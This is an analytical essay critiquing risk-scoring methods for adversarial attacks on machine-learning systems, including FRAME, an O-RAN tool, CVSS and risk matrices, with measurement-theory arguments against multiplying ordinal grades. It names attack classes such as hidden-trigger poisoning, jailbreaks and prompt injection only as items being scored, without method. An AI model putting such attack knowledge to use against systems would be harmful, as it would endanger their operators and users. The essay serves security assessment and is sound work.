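Other experiments err in the opposite direction by understating attackers' success, so no single correction would fix both errors. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that benchmarks have tended to use only undefended substitute models. When attackers could also choose a defended substitute, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet, two standard image datasets.

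Success rates also vary widely within one category of attack. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports tests on network intrusion detection systems in which the strongest techniques transferred to other models with median success rates of 0.82 to 0.88. HopSkipJump, the technique from the O-RAN demonstration, averaged 0.53, and its success depended more on the target. FRAME has one entry for evasion through a substitute model trained on similar data, so it would average over these differences.

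### Impact and the final score

FRAME multiplies feasibility by the success rate to get a likelihood for each mode, then combines the two:

> likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.3, this gives 0.72. Like the AIVSS formula, the calculation treats its inputs as probabilities of independent events. But the rescaled inputs aren't probabilities, and the events may not be independent, since a model that resists an attack in digital form may well resist the physical version too.

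The impact formula is printed as:

> impact = (1 − severity 1) × (1 − severity 2) × …

This can't be right. A severity of 0.8 gives an impact of 0.2, and a second harm of the same severity brings it down to 0.04. Yet the text beside the formula states that impact rises with the number of harms and with their severity. The intended formula was probably:

> impact = 1 − (1 − severity 1) × (1 − severity 2) × …

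Under this version, one harm of 0.8 gives 0.8 and two give 0.96. The published results support it, at least for attacks with a single harm. Evasion using only decisions has one kind of impact in the mapping, wrong outputs for chosen inputs, and these are its scores in the six test systems:

| System | Threat actor | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware filter for email | Outside sender of emails | 7.48 | 1 |
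| Ranking of product images | Seller | 7.48 | 1 |
| Scoring of product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | 5.984 | 1 |
| Relevance of products to a search | Seller | 5.984 | 1 |
| Satellite beam control | Infected devices | 7.389 | 1 |
| Traffic steering in O-RAN | Malicious phones | 5.542 | 3 |

A likelihood can't exceed 1, so a risk score of 7.48 requires an impact of at least 0.748. For the impact to be that high under the printed formula, the owners of the email filter would have had to rate the severity of wrong outputs at about 0.25 or less. But they agreed that evasion was among the most critical threats to their system.

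The same scores help to infer the missing numbers. The lower score for the online shopping systems, 5.984, is exactly 0.8 times 7.48, and the score for traffic steering is 0.75 times the score for the satellite. If only the impact grade differs within each pair, both ratios fit a scale on which Very High is 1, High is 0.8 and Medium is 0.6, since 0.8/1 = 0.8 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Habler and colleagues also graded this harm Medium for traffic steering and scored it 6 out of 10. FRAME therefore probably uses the O-RAN numbers for impact, but it is unknown whether it also uses them for capabilities.

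If this is correct, the likelihood of the attack is 0.748 in all four systems in the top rows of the table, although one scans emails, one ranks images and two process text. FRAME is supposed to choose experiments that match the system, so an identical result to three decimal places is surprising. The program may have fallen back on the same general pool of papers each time.

The probable formula also lets several moderate harms outweigh one serious harm. The mapping assigns some poisoning attacks three kinds of impact: wrong outputs for every input, slower responses and more expensive training. If each is Medium (0.6), the combined impact is 0.94, higher than the 0.8 for a single High harm.

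Finally, FRAME multiplies likelihood by impact and by 10, and caps the result at 10. Neither version of the impact formula can produce a score above 10, so the cap has no effect. It may be left over from an earlier formula, which is a reason for some caution about the reconstruction when an attack has several harms.

### Ruling out impossible attacks

FRAME has rules that set the risk score to 0 for some attacks that are impossible even though none of their factors scores 0. It does this for an attack that needs the model's confidence scores if the attacker can't see them during training or use, and for a white-box attack unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings.

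The O-RAN tool seems to do something similar through an unexplained requirement of 2, so FRAME improves on it by publishing its rules. Those rules may also explain why the two schemes disagree about traffic steering, even though both assume malicious phones as the threat actor. White-box poisoning and white-box evasion lead the O-RAN ranking, while FRAME's top five attacks are all black-box. FRAME's highest score, 7.0, goes to a form of poisoning in which the attacker uses a substitute model to prepare innocent-looking data with a hidden trigger. The O-RAN tool gave poisoning through a substitute model a likelihood of 0.

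FRAME's list better matches what a phone's owner can do, but without the questionnaire answers, nobody can confirm that the rules are the reason.

FRAME's main text classes white-box attacks as infeasible if users see only the model's decisions, but its appendix classes them as feasible even then if the attacker has complete knowledge. The appendix is right, because a company may build its service on a model that anyone can download, and an attacker can then study a downloaded copy however little the service reveals.

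### A worked case: scoring product reviews

The most detailed example is the shopping platform's review-scoring model. FRAME ranked these attacks highest. The last column shows what the scores would be if the operator used adversarial retraining, which means training the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them.

| Attack | Score | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by varying reviews and watching their position | 5.984 | 1.795 |
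| Evasion through a substitute model | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system, guided by measured delays | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system through a substitute model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Copying the model by submitting reviews | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The platform's owners agreed with the original ranking. They worried most about manipulated reviews, which could mislead buyers and harm sellers, and less about delays, which users or staff would soon notice.

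FRAME updates its risk scores incorrectly after retraining. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against retrained models, but the old score already includes a success rate. In the paper's own example, a score of 6.0 and a new rate of 30% give 1.8. If the original rate was 80%, replacing it with the new one would give 6.0 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 2.25. Even if retraining doesn't help and the attack still succeeds 80% of the time, the update cuts the score from 6.0 to 4.8.

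In the review example, the mistake probably doesn't change how the attacks rank. If the impact is 0.8, as the ratios suggest, the original success rate must have been at least 0.748. Replacing it would give the first attack a score of at most 2.40, still below the 2.682 for copying the model. But an operator who used the update to compare defences would overestimate the value of retraining.

### What the evaluation tested

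People who worked on each of the six systems filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the attacks FRAME had ranked highest were the most significant risks. The owners of all six systems broadly agreed, though those of the image-ranking system endorsed only the top three attacks.

Three specialists in adversarial machine learning read the system descriptions and FRAME's output, discussed each case together and filled in one joint questionnaire. They rated FRAME's overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average, with scores from 8 to 10. Their ratings for the attacks in the top five averaged 9.2 for the accuracy of the score and 8.9 for relevance. They also recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system may notice an attack that needs many.

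This shows that informed people find FRAME's lists plausible. If FRAME had ranked tampering with the model's parameters as the most likely attack by a seller on a shopping platform, the owners or specialists would probably have objected. But accepting a reasonable list is much easier than producing the same list independently. FRAME also uses GPT-4o to write a scenario for each of the top five attacks, and well-written scenarios may have made the ranking more convincing.

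The three specialists answered jointly, so their ratings can't show how far they would have agreed with one another. They gave a relevance rating of only 2 out of 10 to an attack that reconstructs training data from the product-relevance system, and Shapira and colleagues treat this as agreement because FRAME had also given the attack a low score. That is reasonable for one attack, but counting low ratings in FRAME's favour makes the test harder to fail.

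Shapira and colleagues also did not compare FRAME with a simple alternative. Evasion using only decisions came first in five of the six systems, and a checklist that always put it first would have matched FRAME's top choice in those five without asking any questions. To find out what the questionnaire and formulas add, they could have asked the specialists to rank the attacks before seeing any scores, then compared those rankings with both FRAME's list and the checklist. They also report no runs with other numbers for the grades or other values of ε, so it is unclear how many of the six top-five lists would stay the same under such changes.

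## What ordinal grades allow, and why multiplying them fails

Grades record only an order, so a ranking of attacks follows from an assessor's answers only if it doesn't depend on the numbers the designer chose for the grades. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, uses a test from measurement theory that calls a statement meaningful if replacing a scale with another allowed version can't change whether the statement is true. An ordinal scale allows any numbers that keep the same order. Marichal's example is an air-quality index that runs from 1 for unhealthy air to 5 for excellent air, but could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23. On the first scale, one unhealthy day and one excellent day average 3, the same as two acceptable days. On the second, the averages are 12 and 8.

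Stevens suggested testing a scale by squaring all its values. If the squared values still serve the scale's purpose, it isn't even an interval scale. Squaring the O-RAN capability scores gives 1, 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which record an assessor's five grades just as well as the originals.

### Two attacks that change places

Attack P requires one Very Easy and one Hard capability, while attack Q requires two Medium ones. On the O-RAN scale, which scores the grades 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 from easiest to hardest, P ranks above Q whether the tool averages the scores or multiplies them. On a scale of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, Q ranks above P with either method. Both scales keep the grades in the same order and score Easy at 0.8, so agreeing on a number for Easy isn't enough to determine the ranking.

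Two published scales with other spacings give results in between:

| Numbers | Very Easy, Medium, Hard | Average of P and of Q | Product of P and of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-RAN | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.36 |
| Umanskiy and colleagues | 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.625 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| NIST's single values, divided by 10 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| Invented | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.55 and 0.60 | 0.18 and 0.36 |

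Umanskiy and colleagues grade threats to industrial control systems and NIST grades attackers, so neither designed a scale for this questionnaire. But the spacing between grades on their scales is no more arbitrary than on the O-RAN scale. Multiplying the grades ranks P first on the first of the three published scales, ties P and Q on the second, and ranks Q first on the third.

P has the higher average when

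> Very Easy − Medium > Medium − Hard

and the higher product when

> Very Easy / Medium > Medium / Hard

The average therefore depends on which of two steps is larger in absolute terms, and the product depends on which is larger in proportion. The questionnaire has no question about either.

### Products and the zero point

If a designer knows the relative sizes of the steps between grades but not where zero belongs, averaging the scores still gives a stable ranking, but multiplying them does not. Suppose one attack has scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and another has two scores of 0.5. The first has the higher average (0.60 to 0.50) and the higher product (0.27 to 0.25). Lowering every score by 0.2 moves the zero point but leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. The first attack still has the higher average (0.40 to 0.30), but the second now has the higher product (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, against 0.7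 × 0.1 = 0.07).

Lowering two scores x and y by an amount c gives

> (x − c)(y − c) = xy − c(x + y) + c²

Subtracting c from every grade lowers the product more for the attack whose grades have the larger sum. Here that attack's lead of 0.02 shrinks by 0.2c and disappears when c is 0.1. A designer who counts the lowest grade as 0 instead of 0.2 shifts the grades by twice that amount.

Velleman and Wilkinson quote the measurement theorist R. Duncan Luce's general rule that a geometric mean, unlike an ordinary average, is legitimate only on a ratio scale. The rule applies to products too, because the product and the geometric mean give the same ranking among attacks with the same number of requirements.

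The O-RAN method averages its capability scores but then multiplies the average by an impact score, so the ranking still depends on where zero is set. The impact grades run from 2 to 10 in steps of 2. If they ran from 0 to 8 in the same steps, with every answer unchanged, at least two pairs of attacks in the published list would change places. White-box resource exhaustion would fall from 5.50 to 4.13, below evasion through a substitute model, which would fall from 5.26 to 4.21. White-box reconstruction of training data would fall from 4.70 to 3.13, below resource exhaustion through a substitute model, which would fall from 4.40 to 3.30.

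Multiplication is the right operation for some quantities, such as expected loss. Multiplying the chance of an incident by its cost ranks incidents the same way in euros and in cents, whereas adding the chance to the cost could rank them differently. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, cite a general result about inputs on ratio scales whose units are chosen independently. If the output must also be on a ratio scale, the only continuous way to combine the inputs is to raise each to some power and multiply the results together with a constant.

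A graded capability score has no true zero. FRAME nevertheless multiplies its scores and then takes the logarithm of the product, although Stevens also reserved logarithms for ratio scales.

### Multiplied grades in engineering standards

In 2015, a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, part of an international series of security standards for industrial control systems, multiplied grades to decide how much protection part of a plant needs. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, examined the method. The assessor grades likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and the product is the risk. A formula then gives the security level:

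> security level = risk / 4 − 1/4, rounded down, and at most 4

The 4 that divides the risk is the level of risk the draft counts as tolerable. Braband notes that the draft doesn't justify it.

Under this formula, a likely threat with a minor impact scores 4 × 2 = 8 and gets level 1, while a possible threat with a moderate impact scores 3 × 3 = 9 and gets level 2. Level 1 means protection against casual or accidental violations, and level 2 means protection against deliberate attacks by simple means, so a one-point difference determines whether the operator has to plan for a deliberate attacker. If "likely" counted as 5 and "certain" as 6, the grades would stay in the same order, but the first threat would score 10, more than the second, and would also get level 2.

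Braband asks what B times C would mean if the draft had used letters instead of numbers for its grades. The grades 2 and 3 are only positions on a list, and the draft gives no reason for multiplying positions instead of adding them. It presents the table and formula as examples, although Braband thinks they were at least meant as a blueprint. He considers the method dangerous as well as unjustified, because users can get a number without thinking about the security of their system.

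Multiplying grades can misrank risks even when the grades stand for real quantities. Braband shows that on scales like those engineers use to rank equipment failures, two scenarios can have the same product although their risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand. This can happen when each grade stands for a multiple of the one below. If every step is a factor of ten, grades of 1 and 4 have the same product as grades of 2 and 2, but the first scenario carries ten times the risk. Adding the grades gives 5 and 4, which is the right order, because the grades are exponents and adding exponents multiplies the quantities they stand for.

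Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems with such scores, several of which concern the arithmetic. Krisper, too, regards the choice between adding, multiplying and weighting as a mere convention.

Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every half year. On his scales, the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane gets 4 and 1. Multiplying the grades gives the car a score of 6 and the plane a score of 4, even though the plane leaks nearly eight times as much oil, 200 litres a year compared with 26. Krisper understates this reversal because he puts the car's yearly total at about 100 litres. Adding the grades would give both a score of 5.

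Some of that error comes from the grading itself. Everything above 10 litres gets the top impact grade, so a leak of 100 litres counts the same as a leak of 11, and no rule for combining grades can restore the difference. Krisper concludes that organisations should avoid risk matrices and estimate probabilities and losses directly. The objections to multiplying grades don't by themselves justify that conclusion. As he acknowledges, people who make numerical estimates can also overlook an important factor or wait years to learn whether they were right. Switching to percentages also doesn't help an assessor who has no basis for choosing between Easy and Medium, because they would have no better basis for choosing between 60% and 80%.

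### What order alone can establish

Suppose two attacks require the same capabilities, and the first attack is at least as easy as the second on every one. Decision theorists say that the first attack dominates the second. If easier grades get higher numbers, the first attack scores at least as high on each capability, whichever numbers are used. Its average, median and minimum scores are therefore at least as high too, and so is the product of its scores if none is negative.

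If the second attack also has an extra requirement, the first still ranks at least as high by product or by minimum, because another score of 1 or less can't raise the product or the minimum. The first attack can rank lower by average, because an extra Very Easy requirement can raise the second attack's average.

Dominance can narrow a choice before anyone argues about weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over new ammunition for the city's police. Ballistics experts rated bullets on how well they would stop an armed person and on how likely they were to cause serious injury or harm bystanders. For all but eight bullets, another bullet was at least as good on both criteria and better on one, so any weighting of the two would have picked one of those eight.

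Dominance rarely ranks a whole list, though. With five grades and two capabilities, it decides two-thirds of the possible comparisons between different combinations of grades. With five capabilities it decides about 15%, and with seven about 6%. It probably decides more in real assessments than these figures suggest, because a well-protected system tends to be hard to attack in several ways at once.

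The assessor can compare more attacks if all the questions share one scale, so that Hard means equally hard whichever question it answers. Which capability has which grade then no longer matters. For two attacks with the same number of requirements, the assessor can sort each attack's grades from easiest to hardest and compare them position by position. If one attack is at least as easy in every position, neither the average nor the product can rank it as harder, whatever positive numbers the assessor assigns to the grades, provided the numbers keep the grades in order.

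If each of two attacks reaches or exceeds some grade more often than the other does, a designer can put either one first by choosing the numbers assigned to the grades. Setting that grade and every grade above it close to 1, and every grade below it close to 0, favours the attack that reaches it more often. For example, P has one Very Easy requirement and Q has none, while Q has two requirements that are Medium or easier and P has only one. Different numbers can therefore put either P or Q first, as in the table of scales.

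With a shared scale, the minimum also passes the relabelling test. Relabelling doesn't change which grade is lowest, so the comparison can't change. Q always scores higher than P on the minimum, because Q's hardest requirement is Medium and P's is Hard. The median works for the same reason, as long as an assessor with an even number of grades picks one of the two middle grades instead of averaging them.

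Marichal and Mesiar found that the most prominent rules of this type use only minimums and maximums. These are enough to grade an attack that has alternative routes, without assigning numbers to the grades. The assessor finds the hardest capability each route requires, and the easiest of these sets the grade for the attack. If one route requires a Very Easy and a Hard capability and the other an Easy and a Medium one, the routes are Hard and Medium, so the attack is Medium.

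Even taking the minimum requires a shared scale across questions. Suppose one attack requires Hard access to data and Easy knowledge of the model, and another requires Easy access to data and Hard knowledge of the model. On a shared scale, they tie at Hard. If each question has its own scale, one designer could score Hard as 0.4 for data and 0.3 for knowledge, which gives the first attack the higher minimum. Another could swap those scores and give the second attack the higher minimum. Both designers preserve the order of answers within each question, but that order doesn't show whether Hard access is harder than Hard knowledge.

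Some questions in the O-RAN questionnaire have their own lists of answers, so the questions don't all share a scale. A designer could create a shared scale by using the same anchors for every question. Checking whether one attack dominates another with the same requirements doesn't need a shared scale, because it only compares answers to the same question.

### The case for doing the arithmetic anyway

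The best-known objection to Stevens is a story, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A retired professor sells shirt numbers to a university's football teams from a vending machine, and the first-year players complain that theirs are too low. A statistician calculates that the numbers in the machine average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16, and that the 1,600 numbers the first-years bought average 50.3. The standard error is 16 / √1600 = 0.4, so the gap of 4 is ten standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only names and can't be multiplied. The statistician replies that this makes no difference to the calculation. The professor then draws more than a billion samples from the machine, and only two have averages as far from 54.3 as the first-years' average.

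Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, answer that the statistician was investigating the machine, not the players. He wanted to know how strongly someone had biased it towards low numbers, and they argue that this bias is on an interval scale. For instance, if someone draws equally from two machines, the bias of the combined draws is halfway between the biases of the two machines. They add that Lord wrote, a year after his paper on football numbers, that scale-independent conclusions about an ordinal property should come from scale-independent methods.

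Lord's argument would apply to an auditor who suspects that one team of assessors enters lower scores than another, because the auditor's question is about the numbers themselves. It doesn't help an operator who wants to know which attack is easier.

Velleman and Wilkinson make a stronger case, arguing that the type of a scale depends on the question and on what else the researcher knows. For most people at a party, the number 126 on a winning raffle ticket only identifies the ticket, but someone who knows that the organisers handed out tickets in order from 1 can also infer that at least 126 people came. They draw on the statistician John Tukey, who warned that treating slightly uneven measurements as mere ranks throws away much of their information.

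This is a fair objection to the strictest form of the relabelling test. An assessor with good anchors may know, for example, that Hard tasks cost between five and twenty times as much as Medium ones. That excludes many relabellings, and a ranking only has to hold under the rest. But Velleman and Wilkinson also want researchers who reach a conclusion to check whether their data can reasonably support the type of scale it requires. An average of capability scores passes that check if the designer can defend the relative sizes of the steps between grades, while a product also requires the designer to justify where the scale puts zero.

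Even with good measurements, an assessor has to choose what to average. Velleman and Wilkinson mention the choice between measuring how long a process takes and how fast it goes. Suppose one attack has steps of one day and nine days, and another has two steps of four days. The second attack is faster by average time per step (four days against five), but the first is faster by average speed (0.56 steps a day against 0.25). An attacker who has to finish both steps cares about the total time, which is ten days for the first attack and eight for the second.

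Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, offers a way to reconcile the two camps by distinguishing measurement that represents how things in the world are related from measurement used only to predict. On this view, a score with no defensible scale could still be useful if it predicted which attacks succeed.

Dawes provides the best evidence that crude sums can predict well. For applicants to graduate study at the University of Oregon, he put a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The totals correlated at 0.48 with the ratings that professors later gave the students. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated at 0.19, although only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison. Equal weights predicted better than the average human judge in all five datasets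 Dawes reports, and random weights with the right signs did at least as well as the judges.

Moderate changes to the weights in a weighted sum have little effect on the overall ranking. Dawes gives the example of two unrelated quantities, X and Y, for which X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

One of his examples suggests that adding can even replace multiplying. Experimenters gave each ellipse in a set a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. A plain sum of the three features correlated at 0.97 with that value.

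Averaging and multiplying capability scores also give similar rankings over most of their range. If every combination of two O-RAN grades is equally common, the average and the product have a correlation of 0.95. They disagree only on whether Very Easy with Very Hard ranks above Medium with Hard. This exception is serious for an operator, because the average rates the attack with the nearly impossible requirement as the easier one.

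Dawes's results also depend on experts choosing the right variables and coding them in the right direction. The O-RAN tool's low score for "Basic" data validation suggests that it may not meet this condition. Most of Dawes's examples had an outcome to check the sums against, such as a later diagnosis or a student's grades.

He does recommend adding variables even when nobody can measure the outcome, if experts know whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome. This is the closest any of these works comes to defending the O-RAN average. But his applicants could offset a weak test score with strong grades, whereas easy access to an input doesn't help an attacker who can't get the model.

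None of these arguments justifies multiplying grades. Lord's statistician does multiply, but only when the question is about the numbers themselves. Velleman and Wilkinson wouldn't forbid multiplying grades, but they would check the result afterwards, and that check requires a zero, which the grades don't have. Dawes's evidence covers only adding scores.

A multiplied score can still support some comparisons. FRAME multiplies a measured success rate by terms calculated from grades. If two attacks have the same grades for capabilities and impact, those terms are equal, and the attack with the higher success rate ranks at least as high whatever numbers the designer chose. If the grades differ, the ranking may depend on how much the success rate must increase to offset the step from Easy to Medium, and the grades don't provide that amount.

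## Evidence on whether raters agree and scores track risk

Researchers can test risk scores by giving several people the same case and comparing their grades, or by comparing scores with later attacks and losses. Assessors who follow the same poor instructions will make the same mistakes, so agreement alone doesn't make a score right. But if one assessor grades an attack Easy and another Hard for the same attacker and system, the ranking depends on who did the assessment. Most of the evidence comes from work on software flaws, engineering and medicine.

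### Agreement among CVSS users

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who score software flaws with CVSS version 3.1. Each participant scored four flaws from written descriptions. The survey focused on three factors: attack vector, user interaction and scope (whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component).

Attack vector is the closest of the three to a question about an attacker's access. One flaw took effect when someone opened a malformed document in Adobe Acrobat. About 60% of participants graded it local, because the faulty program runs on the victim's computer, and 40% graded it network, because the document usually arrives by email. Local is the answer in the official examples. For a flaw in the Google Chrome browser, about 70% chose network, the official answer, and 30% chose local.

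Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected from random answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They found 0.21 for Acrobat and 0.33 for Chrome, and class both as poor. Numbering the four possible grades from 1 to 4 reproduces the Chrome figure. Random answers would have a variance of 1.25, and a 70–30 split between network and local has a variance of 0.84, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.84/1.25 = 0.33. An even split would give 0.20, so the Acrobat result is close to the lowest possible for a group divided between those two answers. The calculation treats the four grades as equally spaced, although the scale is only ordinal, so the coefficient depends on how the grades are numbered.

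Disagreement on one factor doesn't always change the decision. For example, a flaw might be simple to exploit, need a user's click but no account, and do the most damage possible within one component. It scores 7.8 if a rater judges the attack vector to be local and 8.8 if network, and both scores fall in the High band. An organisation that fixes everything rated High would fix the flaw either way, but one that fixes only flaws scoring 8 or more would fix it only at the higher score.

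Nine months later, 59 participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. If that figure counts anyone who changed at least one of four ratings, only about one rating in four had to change to produce it (1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68), which is still a high rate for the same person reading the same description.

These results probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole, because Wunder and colleagues chose factors and flaws that experienced users had described as contentious. But they also concentrated on factors that depend little on context. Participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to grade impact, compared with three times for user interaction. Most questions about attacker capabilities also depend on context. A system's owner has more context than a survey participant, but an outside assessor may not.

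Work experience and knowledge of the CVSS documents mattered less than the problems with the factors themselves. Wunder and colleagues review earlier studies that also found wide differences. In one with 384 participants, 38% of the evaluations gave a different severity from the main US vulnerability database. In another, computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but the scores from those two groups also varied widely.

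CVSS has a specification, a user guide and 29 worked examples, although 30% of the participants had never read any of its documentation. The O-RAN questionnaire has no published anchors, so there is little reason to expect raters to agree more on its answers than on CVSS scores.

Likelihood labels cause similar trouble. A guest post published by Wolters Kluwer compares two definitions of "improbable", one as "virtually improbable and unrealistic" and the other as an incident that "would require a rare combination of factors". An assessor could easily decide that an event meets the second definition but not the first. Krisper adds that people tend to misinterpret probabilities even when a scale defines them exactly. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an international standard on risk assessment that lists significant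 variation between raters among the limitations of risk matrices.

There is less evidence on machine learning. Bitton and colleagues measured agreement only on how capabilities compare in general, and neither the O-RAN method nor FRAME includes a figure for agreement between independent assessors.

### Language models as raters

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, and had language models rate them using four systems: CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating, DREAD and SSVC. DREAD scores an attack out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. SSVC uses a decision tree to recommend how urgently to act.

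The raters were GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI. For each factor, Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three scores and rounded the result. They also read the models' reasoning and questioned answers they thought were wrong.

For the numerical systems, they then calculated each factor's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The eight evasion attacks, for example, scored 7, 7, 6, 8, 6, 8, 9 and 8 for damage, with a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 0.99, so the coefficient is 13%. The black-box jailbreaks scored 8 six times and 9 twice, for a coefficient of 5%.

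These percentages measure how much the scores differ between attacks, not between raters. A low value means that the attacks received similar scores, even if the models disagreed about each one. For one jailbreak, GPT-4o gave exploitability a 6 and the other two models gave it an 8, and the published score is 7. The models could disagree this much on every attack and every published score could still be 7.

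Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the scoring systems fail to separate the attacks. That is true of some factors, such as the attack vector, which was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. This factor therefore contributes almost nothing to their ranking. But the attacks may be alike in this respect, since most of them target models that people use online. The factor could still separate them from an attack that requires physical access to a device.

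The raters may also have caused some of the sameness. GPT-4o at first gave two attacks identical scores. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked for distinct evaluations, it changed three of the scores by one point each, but there is no evidence that the new scores were more accurate.

The coefficient also depends on the scale's zero point. Subtracting 5 from every damage score would leave the gaps between jailbreaks unchanged but raise their coefficient from 5% to 13%. The overall scores also vary more than many of the factors. Under CVSS, the eight prompt injections, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input, range from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical).

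To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the models score nine known software flaws. The models matched the published CVSS grades exactly for seven of the nine, but matched all four SSVC grades for only one. The CVSS grades had been public for years, so the models may have reproduced some of them from training data. Attackers had become less active since the original SSVC assessment, which reasonably explains two of the SSVC differences.

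The corrections make the results harder to interpret because the final scores partly reflect the views of the people asking the questions. When GPT-4o answered that white-box jailbreaks affect only confidentiality, Mansour Bahar and Wazan asked whether these attacks also affect integrity and mentioned a reason to think so. GPT-4o then changed its answer. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but averaging would still hide their disagreements. A test of agreement would need to report each model's uncorrected answers over several runs, alongside independent answers from human experts.

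### When a risk matrix does worse than a coin toss

In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that grading risks can rank them worse than chance. He examined risk matrices, grids that combine a grade for frequency with a grade for severity. His example, as Vatanpour and colleagues describe it, has two grades each for frequency and severity. A hazard is High risk if both grades are high, Low if both are low, and Medium otherwise.

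Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and more severe hazards are rarer, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. Three such hazards would be:

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The matrix ranks B last, although its risk is more than twice that of A or C. With these numbers, every Medium hazard has a lower risk than every Low one. If severity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.75, the matrix gives two randomly chosen hazards different ratings 44% of the time, and always in the wrong order. Even with a coin toss to break ties, it ranks only 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin for every pair.

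This depends on a negative correlation between frequency and severity. Such correlations are probably common, because people work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards. For example, an operator who knows that poisoned training data would be disastrous will guard the data closely, which makes the most harmful attack one of the hardest. Cox acknowledged, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer reproduces, that matrices can do well when the correlation is positive. Schemes with more grades or finer numbers also lose less information than a two-by-two matrix.

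Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, but no infection that the matrix rated Medium carried less risk than one it rated Low. The matrix's main fault was that its Low category covered a thousandfold range of risk.

They found a reversal only after adding four invented infections based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated Medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus rated Low had an estimated risk of 10. They conclude that the problem is real but was limited in practice here. The test also favoured the matrix, because they assigned the severity values by judgement and used them both to place infections in the matrix and to calculate the "true" risks.

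Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like to avoid the worst errors, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. He required that every risk in the top category exceed every risk in the bottom one, that a small change never move a risk directly from the bottom category to the top, and that equal risks get the same rating whenever one of them is in the top or bottom category. Under these requirements, every cell in the lowest row and column must have the lowest rating, and the next row and column can't contain the highest. This is because the lowest frequency grade starts at zero, so it includes catastrophes so unlikely that their expected harm is tiny. The result may not hold if the lowest grades start above zero.

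A US military matrix that Krisper reproduces breaks both rules, because it rates an improbable catastrophe Medium and a remote one High. A safety engineer may have good reasons to flag any catastrophe, however rare, but the rating then reflects a policy on catastrophes rather than an estimate of expected harm.

The same matrix can also misrank ordinary losses. Krisper repeats Cox's example of spilling one ounce of fuel five times an hour versus spilling ten pounds once a week. The small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, but the matrix would arguably rate them Medium and the weekly spill High.

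### Counting up or counting down

*The risk of using risk matrices*, by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, examines how the design of a matrix affects its rankings. It reviews 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended matrices and showed one in use. Higher numbers meant greater risk in 25 of those papers and lower risk in the other five.

When grades are multiplied, the choice of whether a higher number means more or less risk can change the ranking. Suppose threat A has the highest likelihood grade and the lowest impact grade on a five-point scale, while threat B has the middle likelihood grade and the second-lowest impact grade. If 5 means the most risk, A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6, so B ranks as the greater risk. If 1 means the most risk, A scores 1 × 5 = 5 and B scores 3 × 4 = 12, so A ranks as the greater risk because its score is lower. A designer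 who multiplies grades for an attacker's capabilities faces the same choice between scoring ease and scoring difficulty.

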